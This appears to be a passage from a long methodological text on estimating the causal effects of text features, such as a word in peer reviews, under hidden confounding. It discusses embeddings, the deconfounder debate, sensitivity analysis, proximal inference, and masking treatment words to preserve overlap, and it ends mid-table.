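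Each bracket compares cases that received one version of the treatment with all cases that share the same proxy value. In the example, the conference accepts 65% of the papers that the classifier marks as liked. The acceptance rate is 5.2 points higher for those with the word and 8.4 points lower for those without it, so the bias is 5.2 + 8.4 = 13.6 points.

Ma and colleagues propose a way to remove the bias, but it requires the real confounders at some stage. In their medical setting, the model learns from complete patient records and later works from patients' own descriptions of their symptoms. An analyst who has never had the complete records can't use this method.

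### When an embedding is enough

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, worked out when adjusting for an embedding can replace adjusting for the text itself. One of their questions was whether including a theorem helps a paper get accepted. The paper's subject is a confounder, because technical subjects call for theorems and may have different acceptance rates from other subjects. The data didn't list each paper's subject but included its abstract.

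Their result uses two functions of the text w. Q(t, w) is the average outcome among cases with treatment t and text w, and g(w), the *propensity score*, is the probability that a case with text w receives the treatment. If adjusting for the whole text would remove all the confounding, then so does adjusting for any embedding from which one can recover either

- both Q(0, w) and Q(1, w), or
- g(w).

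A confounder has to influence both the treatment and the outcome, so an embedding can discard whatever doesn't help predict one of them.

Veitch and colleagues therefore trained BERT to predict the treatment and the outcome while still training it to predict masked words. They adjust for the encoding, so it has to keep the information about the confounders. Adversarial selection does nearly the opposite, removing that information from the encoding.

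They list three assumptions that nobody can check from the data:

1. The text contains enough information to remove the confounding.
2. The embedding extracts the part of that information that is relevant to the treatment and the outcome.
3. The models that estimate Q and g approach the true functions as the data grow.

Their experiments show how much the estimated effect depends on how information is extracted from the text. In one test with real abstracts and simulated decisions, the true effect was 6 points and the unadjusted difference was 14. Adjusting with their embedding of the abstracts gave 7 or 9 points, depending on the formula. Adjusting with word counts from the same abstracts gave 13 or 14, so it removed almost none of the confounding, and adjusting with an ordinary BERT embedding of them gave −25 and −28.

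In the actual decisions on 11,778 computer science papers, the acceptance rate was 21 points higher for papers with a theorem before adjusting for the abstracts, and 16 or 18 points higher after. For papers with fashionable words in the title, such as "deep" or "neural", the difference changed from +8 points to −2 or −3. These results suggest that the abstracts contain some of the confounding, but we can't tell from them how much of the remaining difference for theorems is an effect. Able researchers may be more likely both to prove theorems and to write papers that are accepted, and an abstract may contain little information about ability.

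Veitch and colleagues also simulated a confounder that was partly absent from the text. The estimates got worse as the missing part grew, but they were always better than with no adjustment, and Veitch and colleagues call the method robust to violations of its assumptions. In other cases, partial adjustment can make an estimate worse. If the subject pushes the estimate up by 10 points and the authors' ability pushes it down by 10, the unadjusted estimate is correct, and adjusting for the subject alone makes it 10 points too low.

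The theorem example is also convenient because the treatment lies outside the text used for adjustment, as Veitch and colleagues require. If the treatment is a word in a review, an embedding of that review will also encode the treatment, and Neubrander and colleagues warn that this can destroy overlap.

Later research has improved the extraction step but has not made the first assumption easier to check. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) shows that, under its model of how texts arise, adjusting for an embedding is valid exactly when adjusting for the text's mixture of topics is valid. Applying this result to a general-purpose pretrained embedding requires assuming that the embedding fits that model. A low-dimensional embedding isn't automatically safe either, because its dimensions may have little to do with the confounder.

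*Reading Between the Lines* (2026) argues that neural networks suit embeddings better than the usual choice of estimator, and tests this on data built so that the text contains the confounder. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) similarly simulates confounding from the labels of film reviews. Such tests are a fair way to compare estimators, but researchers can't use them to check whether the abstracts or tweets in a real study contain the confounder.

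*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by using a language model to infer the missing variables from the recorded text and tables. This could help when the records contain clues that nobody has turned into variables. In world two, a language model might well identify reviewers' opinions as a factor. But if the records contain only the word and the decision, it cannot determine which papers the reviewers liked.

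### Can many causes reveal a hidden one?

Wang and Blei proposed a bolder method, the *deconfounder*, which seems well suited to text. It is meant for studies with many possible causes at once, such as all the actors in a film or, in our case, all the words in a review. A confounder that affects many of the causes will make them occur together. If reviewers who like a paper tend to write "elegant", "convincing" and "thorough", we should be able to infer their opinion from how these words occur together.

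The method has three steps:

1. Fit a *factor model*, which gives each text a hidden variable Z such that the words are independent of each other once Z is known. Topic models are of this type.
2. Estimate Z for each text from its words.
3. Adjust for the estimate as if it were the confounder.

Wang and Blei point out that an analyst can check how well the factor model fits the words. They assume that there is no hidden *single-cause confounder*, which is one that affects the outcome and only one of the causes. They accept that nobody can test this assumption, but it is weaker than assuming there are no hidden confounders at all.

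Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, object that a variable can make the causes independent of each other without making them independent of the potential outcomes. Their counterexample is easy to put in terms of reviews. Suppose two words have no effect on decisions. For papers that the conference will accept, reviewers use exactly one of the two words, and for papers it will reject, they use both or neither. All four combinations are equally common:

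| First word | Second word | Decision, whatever the review says |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Reject |
| No | Yes | Accept |
| Yes | No | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | Reject |

The two words are independent, so a factor model finds no pattern to explain and there seems to be nothing to adjust for. Yet together they predict the decision perfectly, and an analyst would conclude that using exactly one of them gets a paper accepted. Real reviewers don't behave like this, but the example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

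D'Amour raises a more general difficulty. If the words leave some doubt about whether the reviewer liked a paper, the data don't determine how strongly the opinion affects the decision among papers with the same wording, and different answers imply different effects for the words. If the words reveal the opinion with certainty, no liked paper has the same wording as a disliked one, so overlap fails and we can't observe what would happen to a liked paper with a disliked paper's wording. D'Amour proves that if there is any confounding, determining the effects requires further assumptions about the form of the relationship between the causes, the confounder and the outcome. In one of his examples, the data are equally compatible with the true effects, effects of the opposite sign and effects nearly twice as large. Imai and Jiang (2019), in their *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes"*,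 agree that the method needs extra restrictions and warn that these may severely limit its use.

In a reply from the same year, Wang and Blei insist that the premise is correct. Their theorems require the causes to *pinpoint* the hidden variable, meaning that its value can be calculated exactly from them, which becomes possible as the number of causes grows without limit. They concede that adjusting for the substitute makes estimates noisier, and they advise against using the method when the causes affect each other, as in a time series. Early the next year, in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020), they refine the assumptions and note that the counterexamples don't satisfy them.

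Ogburn and colleagues accept that the refined assumptions are sufficient for a factor model to control for confounding, and call the revised claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial". But they argue that some of the original theorems now fail because they refer to averages over impossible cases. If the causes determine the confounder, a set of causes can occur with only one value of the confounder, so the average outcome for those causes with any other value is undefined.

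Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, ask what the factor model contributes even when its assumptions hold. The substitute confounder is calculated from the causes, so it is some function f(A) of them, and

E[Y | A, f(A)] = E[Y | A]

f(A) adds no information to a regression that already includes all the causes. Grimmer and colleagues prove that an ordinary regression on all the causes also approaches the right answer under the deconfounder's assumptions. In a simulation where every effect was 10, the regression's typical error fell from 0.333 with three causes to 0.014 with a hundred. A version of the deconfounder that uses only some of the causes was still off by 10. Grimmer and colleagues also repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither approach was reliably better.

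Grimmer and colleagues also reran Wang and Blei's analysis of film revenue. The actor with the largest estimated effect was Stan Lee, the comics writer, whose cameos in Marvel films last 200 seconds in total. The deconfounder estimated that his presence multiplied the films' revenue by 9.3 and added $15.5 billion. Ordinary regression gave almost the same figure. When Grimmer and colleagues adjusted for the films' budgets, he dropped out of the top five. A film's budget affects the casting of many actors, so it is the kind of confounder that the deconfounder should have found.

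For word lists, the critics have the stronger case. The theory requires each confounder to affect an unlimited number of causes, but a review contains only a few hundred words. It also requires that the words not influence each other, but writers choose each word partly because of the ones before it, so text resembles the time series that Wang and Blei exclude. Single-cause confounders are also easy to imagine. For example, whether a paper contains a proof may affect its chances of acceptance and its use of the word "proof", but hardly any other word.

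### How strong would the confounder have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than giving a single answer. If the confounder is either present or absent and has the same effect on acceptance in papers with and without the word, the bias is that effect times the difference in the confounder's frequency between the two groups. This is the same product as in a regression that omits a confounder.

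In world two, a reviewer liking a paper raises its chance of acceptance by 50 points, and reviewers like 70% of the papers with the word and 30% of those without it. The bias is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is the whole gap. If liking added only 25 points, it would explain 10 of the 20 points and leave 10 for the word. Neither factor can be larger than 1, so a confounder of this kind that changes acceptance by less than 20 points can't explain the whole gap, however unevenly it is spread between papers with and without the word.

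Medical researchers often use the *E-value*, which *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes as now widely used in observational studies. It works with ratios. Papers with the word are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to get in, and for a ratio R above 1 the formula is

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.37

A confounder could therefore account for the whole association if it were 2.37 times as common among papers with the word and also made acceptance 2.37 times as likely. If both ratios were smaller, it could not. In world two the ratios are 70 / 30 = 2.33 and 75 / 25 = 3. The first is slightly below 2.37, but the second is far enough above it to compensate. The older Cornfield inequality sets a separate minimum of 1.5 for each ratio here.

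The arithmetic is easy, but someone still has to judge whether a confounder of that strength is plausible, and that can't be determined from the data. In peer review it plainly is plausible, since a reviewer's opinion affects both the wording and the decision. A 20-point gap would then be weak evidence that the word matters, but much stronger evidence if it remained after adjusting for the reviewers' scores.

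Measured confounders can give a rough idea of how strong a hidden one would have to be. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the total confounding bias among the recorded variables, based on how the bias changes as each one is added to the adjustment. If leaving out the paper's subject creates a bias of 5 points, a hidden confounder would need to be about four times as important to explain 20 points. But the method assumes that adjusting for all the recorded variables removes all the confounding, so its scores don't directly measure a hidden confounder. Brockschmidt and colleagues also point out that the biases from several missing confounders can cancel out, so a bias of zero doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

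The factor models behind the deconfounder may be more useful for sensitivity analysis than in their original role. D'Amour (2019), in *Comment: Reflections on the Deconfounder*, notes that many sensitivity analyses assume a similar hidden variable. An analyst can then vary the assumed link between that variable and the outcome, and report the range of effects that fit the data.

### Negative controls

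A *negative control* is a variable that the hidden confounder affects but the treatment can't. The reviewers' notes to the editor are an example. Each reviewer wrote the note before the review, so the word in the review can't have changed it.

In world two, the classifier marks 62% of the papers with the word as liked (124 of 200), compared with 38% of those without it (76 of 200). The word seems to have an "effect" of 24 percentage points on something that happened before anyone used it, so the two groups of papers must already have differed. In world one, the notes would be equally favourable in both groups.

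So the notes can distinguish two worlds that the acceptance table could not, but only under certain assumptions. The word must not influence the notes, which would be doubtful if reviewers drafted the review first. The notes must also reflect the confounder. If they contain only remarks about formatting, the two groups will look alike in world two as well, and an analyst who takes this as proof that there is no confounding will be wrong. A difference between the groups can also mislead, because reviewers with a lively style may write cheerful notes and favour the word without their style affecting decisions.

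### Two proxies instead of one

D'Amour uses "negative controls" as another name for proxy variables, because the same kind of variable can both reveal hidden confounding and help correct for it. With two suitable proxies, researchers can recover the effect without observing the confounder. This method is called *proximal causal inference*, and Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) adapted it to text in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*.

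Call the proxies Z and W, the hidden confounder U, the treatment T and the measured confounders C. The method requires that

- Z and W are independent of each other once U and C are known
- W doesn't depend on the treatment once U and C are known
- Z doesn't depend on the outcome once T, U and C are known
- both proxies carry enough information about U.

If U has only two values, proxies that predict it at all satisfy the last condition.

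To apply this to world two, suppose each reviewer also mentions the paper in an email to a colleague before writing the review. A second classifier marks the emails, also with 80% accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the classifier that marks the notes. Let Z be the mark from the note and W the mark from the email.

| | W says "liked" | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Word present, Z says "liked" | 74.2% | 70.2% |
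| Word present, Z says "not liked" | 42.1% | 43.4% |
| Word absent, Z says "liked" | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Word absent, Z says "not liked" | 25.8% | 29.8% |

In all four groups, the acceptance rate is 8.3% plus 0.833 times the share of papers that W marks as liked, so the groups lie on one straight line. The groups with the word have higher acceptance rates only because reviewers like more of the papers in them. If the word itself added 10 points, the two groups with the word would lie 10 points above the line through the other two. Because all four lie on the same line, the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Adjusting for either proxy alone would have left an estimated effect of 13.6 points.

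The general method looks for a *bridge function* h that satisfies

E[Y | t, z, c] = Σ_w h(t, w, c) × P(w | t, z, c)

and then calculates

E[Y(t)] = Σ_{w,c} h(t, w, c) × P(w, c)

In the example, h is 91.7% when W is "liked" and 8.3% when W is "not liked", whether or not the word is present. Half the papers are marked "liked" and half "not liked", so the potential acceptance rate is 50% both with and without the word.

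Chen and colleagues used a simple version with two linear regressions. The first predicts W from the treatment, Z and the measured confounders. The second predicts the outcome from the treatment, the predicted W and the measured confounders. The treatment's weight in the second regression is the estimated effect.

A doctor may choose between two stroke drugs partly because of a patient's irregular heart rhythm, which is missing from the structured records. Chen and colleagues use language models to judge from pre-treatment notes whether a patient is likely to have the condition, and the answers serve as two proxies for it. The proxies have to come from separate notes, such as a nurse's notes and a heart scan report, because anything peculiar to a shared note would affect both answers. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, separate texts gave estimates of 1.304 and 1.343, while using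 the same text for both proxies gave 1.430 and 1.407.

Experiments with real notes and simulated treatments and outcomes also needed two different language models. One model is enough in theory, but using only one gave more biased estimates, perhaps because it tended to give similar answers whatever the note said. Even separate notes can share a hidden influence. For example, one patient had lung cancer, which wasn't among the recorded variables but affected both notes.

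Since the conditions are untestable, Chen and colleagues suggest using the odds ratio between the two proxies as a warning sign. The ratio is 1 if the proxies are unrelated, so a value near 1 suggests that at least one of them is uninformative. A very high value suggests that something besides U connects them. They set the upper limit at 2 and found that estimates had low bias in the two hospital settings that passed but were biased in the others.

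That limit of 2 shouldn't become a rule. In world two, both proxies mark 136 of the 400 papers "liked" and another 136 "not liked", and they disagree on 64 papers in each direction. The odds ratio is 136² / 64² = 4.5, so a limit of 2 would reject two valid proxies because they are fairly accurate. Chen and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst and acknowledge that a badly chosen limit can let biased estimates through.

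Recent work relaxes other parts of the method. *ProximalFM* (2026) covers a more general case in which Z may be directly related to the treatment and W may directly affect the outcome. Jung's method in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) does not assign roles to the proxies. It learns a short summary of the proxies and other variables that makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, then adjusts for that summary. It also avoids solving for a bridge function, which is difficult when the proxies have many dimensions, as embeddings do.

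*Multiple Causes* (2019) suggests that in a study with many causes, some can act as proxies for others. For text, that would mean using some of a review's words as evidence of the reviewer's opinion while estimating the effect of another word, the treatment. But a reviewer who chooses the treatment word may change the rest of the sentence to suit it. Chen and colleagues' rule of using only text from before the treatment would exclude these proxy words. Following that rule would require something like the notes and emails in world two, which a collection of finished reviews doesn't include.

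## Overlap: comparing texts with and without the feature

Adjusting for everything a text contains can make overlap fail. Researchers may want to adjust this broadly because they cannot test for hidden confounders. A review's subject, length, tone and technical vocabulary might all be confounders, and a modern language model can encode all of them at once. But the treatment is also in the text, so an encoding rich enough to capture every confounder will probably capture the treatment too. Overlap then fails because no two texts share an encoding and differ in the treatment.

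Overlap fails completely when we adjust for the full text, because two reviews with exactly the same words can't differ in whether they contain "rigorous". The probability of the word given the text is always 0 or 1, so the adjustment formula is missing one of its two averages. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, call an effect defined this way "fundamentally impossible to estimate", even in experiments where readers receive texts at random. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem because it doesn't change the texts themselves, and posts with profanity may still be about different topics from posts without it.

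At the invented conference, "rigorous" appears in 20% of the reviews in subject A and 80% of those in subject B. Adjusting for the subject gives the right answer, 15 points. Suppose the conference didn't record the subject and an analyst adjusts for an encoding of the reviews instead. If the encoding contains the subject but not the word, the answer is still 15 points. If it contains both, the papers fall into four groups, and in each group either all the reviews have the word or none do. Most software still produces an estimate, because a regression extrapolates the missing averages.

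### How much overlap an encoding leaves

Neubrander and colleagues call this the confounder trap. Let T be the treatment, C the other properties of the text that need adjusting for, and b the encoding. They show that the adjustment formula still works with b in place of C under four assumptions:

1. Consistency holds, and one text's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.
2. Among texts with the same C and the same b, the average potential outcomes don't depend on whether the text has the treatment.
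3. Once b is known, C doesn't improve the prediction of the potential outcomes, so the encoding has kept everything in C that matters for the outcome.
4. Overlap holds for the encoding.

Keeping everything in C calls for a rich encoding, while overlap calls for one that leaves the treatment uncertain. To measure that uncertainty, let g(b) be the probability that a text with encoding b has the treatment, and let

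R_b = E[ min( g(b), 1 − g(b) ) ]

This is the error rate of the best possible guess about the treatment from the encoding. For any α between 0 and 0.5, Neubrander and colleagues prove that

P( α ≤ g(b) ≤ 1 − α ) ≤ R_b / α

If a text's treatment probability lies between α and 1 − α, even the best guess about whether it was treated is wrong with probability at least α. If a share s of all texts lies in this range, those texts contribute at least s × α to the error rate R_b, so s can't be larger than R_b / α.

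For example, suppose the best guess is wrong for 1% of texts and α is 0.1. Then at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10% of the texts have treatment probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The share could be much smaller, since the error rate would also be 1% if 2% of the texts had a probability of 0.5 and the encoding determined the treatment exactly for the rest.

The bound is useful only when R_b is well below α. At the conference, the best guess from the subject alone is "absent" in A and "present" in B, which is wrong 20% of the time. The bound is then 200%, which is uninformative. Every paper's probability of having the feature, given its subject, is between 0.1 and 0.9.

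A low error rate can also have a harmless cause. If a word appears in 1% of reviews at random, someone who always guesses "absent" is wrong 1% of the time. Every review then has a treatment probability of 0.01, which is outside the range of 0.1 to 0.9. But because this probability is the same for all reviews, the few that contain the word are comparable to the rest. The error rate should therefore be compared with that of always guessing the more common answer.

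The ideal benchmark is the error rate of the best guess of the treatment from the true confounders. This rate is 20% for "rigorous", but it is unknown in real data. An encoding with a lower rate reveals more about the treatment than the confounders do, and one with a higher rate misses some of the confounding.

### Violations that are only apparent

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that comparison can still be possible when a text reveals the treatment. In a polite complaint, for example, "thank you" may reveal only the politeness. They divide a text into the part that depends only on the treatment, the part that depends only on other properties, such as the topic, and the part that depends on both. An analyst can leave out the first part and adjust for the other two, so overlap has to hold only for those two. This gives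 a direct effect, which excludes any influence that politeness has by changing those two parts.

Nobody knows which words belong to which part, so Gui and Veitch instead adjust for each text's predicted outcomes with and without the treatment. At the conference, these predictions are 65% and 50% for every paper in subject A, and 40% and 25% for every paper in subject B, whatever the reviews contain. The predictions identify the subject but not the word, so the treatment probabilities go back to 0.2 and 0.8.

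The two numbers are hard to learn. A network has to predict how a paper would fare if its reviews contained "rigorous", but it can learn this only from papers whose reviews do contain the word. It then has to apply what it learned to the other papers. Those predictions should not depend on the word's absence, but training does not guarantee this.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes and true effects of 0 or 1. When the outcomes were noisy, the average error was at most 0.09, compared with about 0.5 for a simpler method that uses only the predicted outcomes. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, far less often than they should, but the simpler method's intervals almost never contained it.

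Gui and Veitch then applied their method to complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely response. After adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the chance by 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. Gui and Veitch find this intuitive, but such a narrow interval is suspect because similar intervals often missed the true effect in the simulations. The simpler method gave 19.5 points, which is weak support because both estimates use the same predicted outcomes.

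Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) gave Gui and Veitch's method a harder test in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*. They used political arguments written by real people, along with trustworthy estimates of how humble wording affects readers. They then selected texts and altered ratings so that respectfulness became a confounder. Neither Gui and Veitch's method nor TextCause, an earlier method that also predicts outcomes with a language model, recovered the effects. Weighting based on plain word counts almost always did.

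Tierney and colleagues blame lost overlap for the wrong estimates from Gui and Veitch's method. In every run, the method gave at least one text an estimated treatment probability of exactly 0 or 1, although the test was built to satisfy overlap. When the outcome was how aggressive a text seemed, 33% of the texts had estimated probabilities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 with the language model, compared with 17% with word counts. But when the outcome was how persuasive readers found the text, only 15% fell outside that range with the language model and its estimate was still wrong, so lost overlap can't be the whole explanation. Tierney and colleagues also suspect that the network failed to learn the confounding, since its estimates resembled the unadjusted differences.

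### Masking the treatment words

Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the treatment from the text before a model learns the encoding. This is easiest when a known list of words defines the treatment, because the analyst can delete those words. If the rest of the text carries no information about the treatment beyond what the confounders carry, overlap still holds. The treatment probability given any encoding of the remaining text is then an average of the true probabilities, so it can't fall outside their range. In the conference example, it would always lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

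That condition can fail. If reviewers often write "mathematically rigorous", deleting the second word leaves the first one as a clue.

Deletion suits models that ignore word order. For networks that read words in sequence, Neubrander and colleagues replace each listed word with a placeholder. The placeholders can also reveal the treatment, for instance if treated texts contain one listed word and the others contain none. They therefore train the network on masked texts but compute the final encodings from the original texts. Because the listed words are masked during training, the network can't learn to link them to the treatment, so it should make little use of them, though this isn't guaranteed. Neubrander and colleagues prove that overlap worsens gradually as more information leaks through, but an analyst can't measure how much leaks.

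Another approach is to encode the full text and then erase everything in the encoding that predicts the treatment, as LEACE does for linear predictions. This removes too much, because a confounder by definition helps to predict the treatment. If the encoding can't be used to predict whether "rigorous" appears, it can't contain the text's subject either. Adversarial selection has the reverse problem, since removing the subject also removes the word.

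Neubrander and colleagues compared these options in 1,000 simulations. They generated documents from a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. They based the model's settings on Associated Press articles. One topic supplied the treatment words, another supplied the words of the untreated documents, and the other eighteen were possible confounders. The true effect was 0.5.

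| | No adjustment | Full text | Masked text | Full text after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias with weighting | 0.110 | 0.0895 | 0.0085 | 0.110 |
| Bias with regression | 0.110 | 0.0189 | 0.0093 | 0.110 |
| Documents with extreme treatment probabilities | – | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0.02% |

"Extreme" here means below 0.1 or above 0.9. Weighting counts each treated document 1/g times and each untreated one 1/(1 − g) times, so that the two groups resemble each other. At the conference, each paper whose reviews contain "rigorous" counts 1/0.2 = 5 times if it is in subject A and 1/0.8 = 1.25 times if it is in subject B. The 20 papers from A and the 80 from B then have equal total weight, and the estimate is the correct 15 points.

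Neubrander and colleagues raised probabilities below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowered those above 0.9 to 0.9 to avoid enormous weights. If an encoding reveals the word, every paper gets the same weight, 1/0.9, and the estimate equals the unadjusted difference. This explains why weighting with the full text removed so little of the bias.

Regression did much better with the full text because the simulated outcomes were a linear function of the topics, so extrapolating happened to work. Masking still had the smaller squared error in 64% of the runs. In one variant, with topics and words spread more evenly, masking brought no improvement because regression on the full text was already very accurate.

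Good overlap doesn't guarantee that an adjustment reduces bias. In the LEACE column, almost no document had an extreme treatment probability, but the bias was exactly the same as without adjustment. This is because LEACE removes every linear link between the encoding and the treatment, so adding the encoding to a linear regression doesn't change the treatment's weight.

Feldman and colleagues find the same mixing of treatment and confounders in texts generated by steering a language model, and they propose residualizing the covariates to correct for it.

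### Product reviews and complaints

The next test used real language. Neubrander and colleagues took about 13,500 Amazon texts about health and personal care products, keeping only those whose sentiment words were all positive or all negative. The treatment was positive wording. They extracted possible confounders, such as the type of product, and simulated the outcomes. Their network also had an *overlap penalty*, an extra term in training that discourages treatment probabilities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows the mean squared error over 100 runs, for outcomes that were either yes-or-no or an amount:

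| | Yes-or-no, weak confounding | Yes-or-no, strong | Amount, weak | Amount, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.367 | 1.124 |
| TextCause | 0.024 | 0.057 | 0.275 | 0.613 |
| Two predicted outcomes, extreme cases dropped | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.062 |
| Two predicted outcomes, extreme values limited | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Masking and penalty | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
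| Masking only | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| Penalty only | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.065 |

Masking with the penalty beat the earlier methods in three settings and came close in the fourth. Gui and Veitch's method ("two predicted outcomes" in the table) left 2% to 6% of the texts with treatment probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 87% to 98% for masking with the penalty.

Masking without the penalty was about as accurate, although only 16% to 27% of its probabilities lay in that range. With strong confounding and a yes-or-no outcome, masking alone had less than half the error of the full method. Neubrander and colleagues note that the range is only a convention, and that true confounders may produce more extreme probabilities. They also found that a very heavy penalty put nearly all the probabilities in the range but tended to increase the error, because it suppressed confounding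 that the network needed. The penalty alone still had less error than no adjustment in every case, which is useful because the penalty doesn't require a list of treatment words.

This test favours masking in one respect, because Neubrander and colleagues extracted the confounders from the masked texts, so the sentiment words couldn't contain any confounding that the rest of the text lacked. In practice, sentiment words sometimes do. "Delicious", for example, is positive but also reveals that the product is food or drink, and masking it hides both facts. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge that treatment words may carry information needed for adjustment.

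They then returned to the consumer complaints to test whether hedging affects the chance of a timely response. They paired late complaints with the most similar timely ones and kept the 4,000 closest pairs. The treated group was the quarter of complaints with the most hedging relative to words that assert confidence, and the untreated group was the quarter with the least. The unadjusted effect of hedging was −0.033, a drop of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a timely response. With masking, the effect was −0.006, and every treatment probability was between 0.1 and 0.9.

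Neubrander and colleagues conclude that hedging probably has no effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than the change in the estimate suggests. The masked estimate has a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.023, which includes the original estimate of −0.033, so the data are consistent with a small harmful effect as well as with none. The pairing also made half the complaints late by design, so we can learn little about complaints in general from the size of any difference. The results better support the more modest conclusion that most of the evidence for an effect of hedging disappears when similar texts are compared.

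### Adjusting for fewer words

Overlap can seem to fail even when the treatment isn't part of the text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) studies whether intravenous fluids help intensive-care patients at risk of sepsis. The clinical notes record possible confounders that the structured data lack, such as a patient's confusion or a doctor's uncertainty about the diagnosis. The notes also contain thousands of words unrelated to the treatment decision.

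With that many words, some will be more common among the treated patients by chance, and a model will use them to predict treatment. The estimated probabilities then move towards 0 and 1, even though similar patients could have been either treated or untreated. Zhang and Cai call this an *observational-level positivity violation*. They simulated data with a single confounder and good overlap, then replaced the confounder with a growing number of sparse proxies. As they added proxies, the estimated probabilities were more often below 0.03 or above 0.97.

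Their solution is to adjust for a *rationale*, a small selection of words meant to contain all the confounding. One model predicts the treatment from these words and another predicts the outcome. If the selection is sufficient, the two models' errors should be independent, so dependence between them is evidence that the selection left something out. Zhang and Cai report more stable estimates and better overlap than with existing methods, in tests on partly simulated data and real hospital records.

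The check can reject a selection but can't prove that one is sufficient, and the method assumes that the full notes contain every confounder. If the treatment is a word in the text, an analyst would have to mask that word first. The word predicts itself perfectly, so a program that looks for words related to the treatment may well select it.

### What an analyst can measure

Poor overlap, unlike hidden confounding, can be detected from the data. An analyst can train a classifier to predict the treatment from the encoding and test it on new texts. The best possible classifier would make no more errors than this one, so the measured error rate is an upper limit on R_b. If the error rate is 1% and half the texts have the treatment, the encoding predicts the treatment almost perfectly. A high error rate is less informative, because another classifier may still predict the treatment well, as Elazar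 and Goldberg found. Plotting the estimated treatment probabilities for both groups also helps. For Gui and Veitch's method on the Amazon texts, at least 85% of these probabilities were exactly 0 or 1.

A classifier can detect a failure of overlap in an encoding by showing that the treated and untreated texts lie far apart. *CausalSent* (2025), a study of film reviews, argues that overlap can't be measured there because the treatment and the confounders can't be separated. That does prevent the classifier from showing whether the treatment words or the confounders caused the failure. Masking can help if the treatment words did, but if the confounders did, there may be no comparable texts to find.

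Running the classifier again with the listed words masked partly shows what separates texts with the feature from texts without it. If accuracy falls from 99% to 80%, the listed words accounted for most of the separation. If it stays at 99%, something else in the text predicts the treatment almost perfectly. This could be a confounder or another sign of the treatment that the list omitted.

None of these measurements shows that the encoding has kept the confounders. Ben-Michael and Branson therefore recommend starting with rich features, because an analyst can test for overlap but can't test whether the features are sufficient. The analyst then finds where treated and untreated texts overlap and estimates the effect only there. This is sensible, but it limits what the estimate describes. If only 5% of the reviews have comparable counterparts, the estimate may not apply to the other 95%. And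 if the features omit something that influences readers and tends to accompany the treatment, the estimate combines both effects.

### Creating comparable texts

Researchers who can run an experiment can choose their texts to improve overlap. Ben-Michael and Branson draw a large number of texts from a language model or a database, then select among them with probabilities chosen so that texts with and without the feature are similar, on average, in their other features. A closer match may make the selected texts less representative of ordinary writing, and the method lets researchers decide how to balance the two.

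Tierney and colleagues had people write the missing texts. One group of participants wrote 343 arguments about climate change, gun control or immigration, about half of them in an intellectually humble style, which means respecting other views and admitting uncertainty. A second group edited each argument to reverse its humility while preserving everything else. A third group rated the originals and the edits without knowing the purpose of the comparison.

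They learned the definition of intellectual humility only after giving these ratings. The estimate is the average difference in ratings between the humble and non-humble versions of each argument, so anything the editors left unchanged cancels out.

On a five-point scale, humble wording made an argument seem 0.57 points less aggressive, but 0.17 points less informative and 0.16 points less persuasive to the reader. It had no clear effect on how articulate the argument seemed or how persuasive readers thought it would be to other people.

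These estimates require no encoding or list of confounders, but they depend on the editors changing only the intended feature. Tierney and colleagues asked participants to rate each text's humility and discarded the 6% of edits that had moved it in the wrong direction. This check confirms that humility changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. In one pair, the original demands that gun control pass "immediately", and the humble version has "soon" instead. The edit makes the text more modest but also makes its demand less urgent, and either change might make it less persuasive.

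## Whether a word, a style or a whole text is the cause

Changing "immediately" to "soon" makes a demand both humbler and less urgent, so an experimenter who measures the effect of the edit still has to decide what counts as the cause. The same problem applies to importance scores. Suppose deleting "explore" from a course description lowers a model's predicted enrolment by five students. The score measures the effect of an edit to the model's input, which could correspond to several different changes to the real catalogue.

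*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) uses a course catalogue as its example. The description of a regression course lists its topics and a prerequisite, and 34 students enrol. The description of a causal inference course in the same department opens with a question, and 51 enrol. An instructor who wants more students for the regression course could copy the causal inference description, insert a word such as "explore", or rewrite the text in a less formal style.

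| Change | Is the effect well defined? | Can data estimate it? | Can the instructor use it? |
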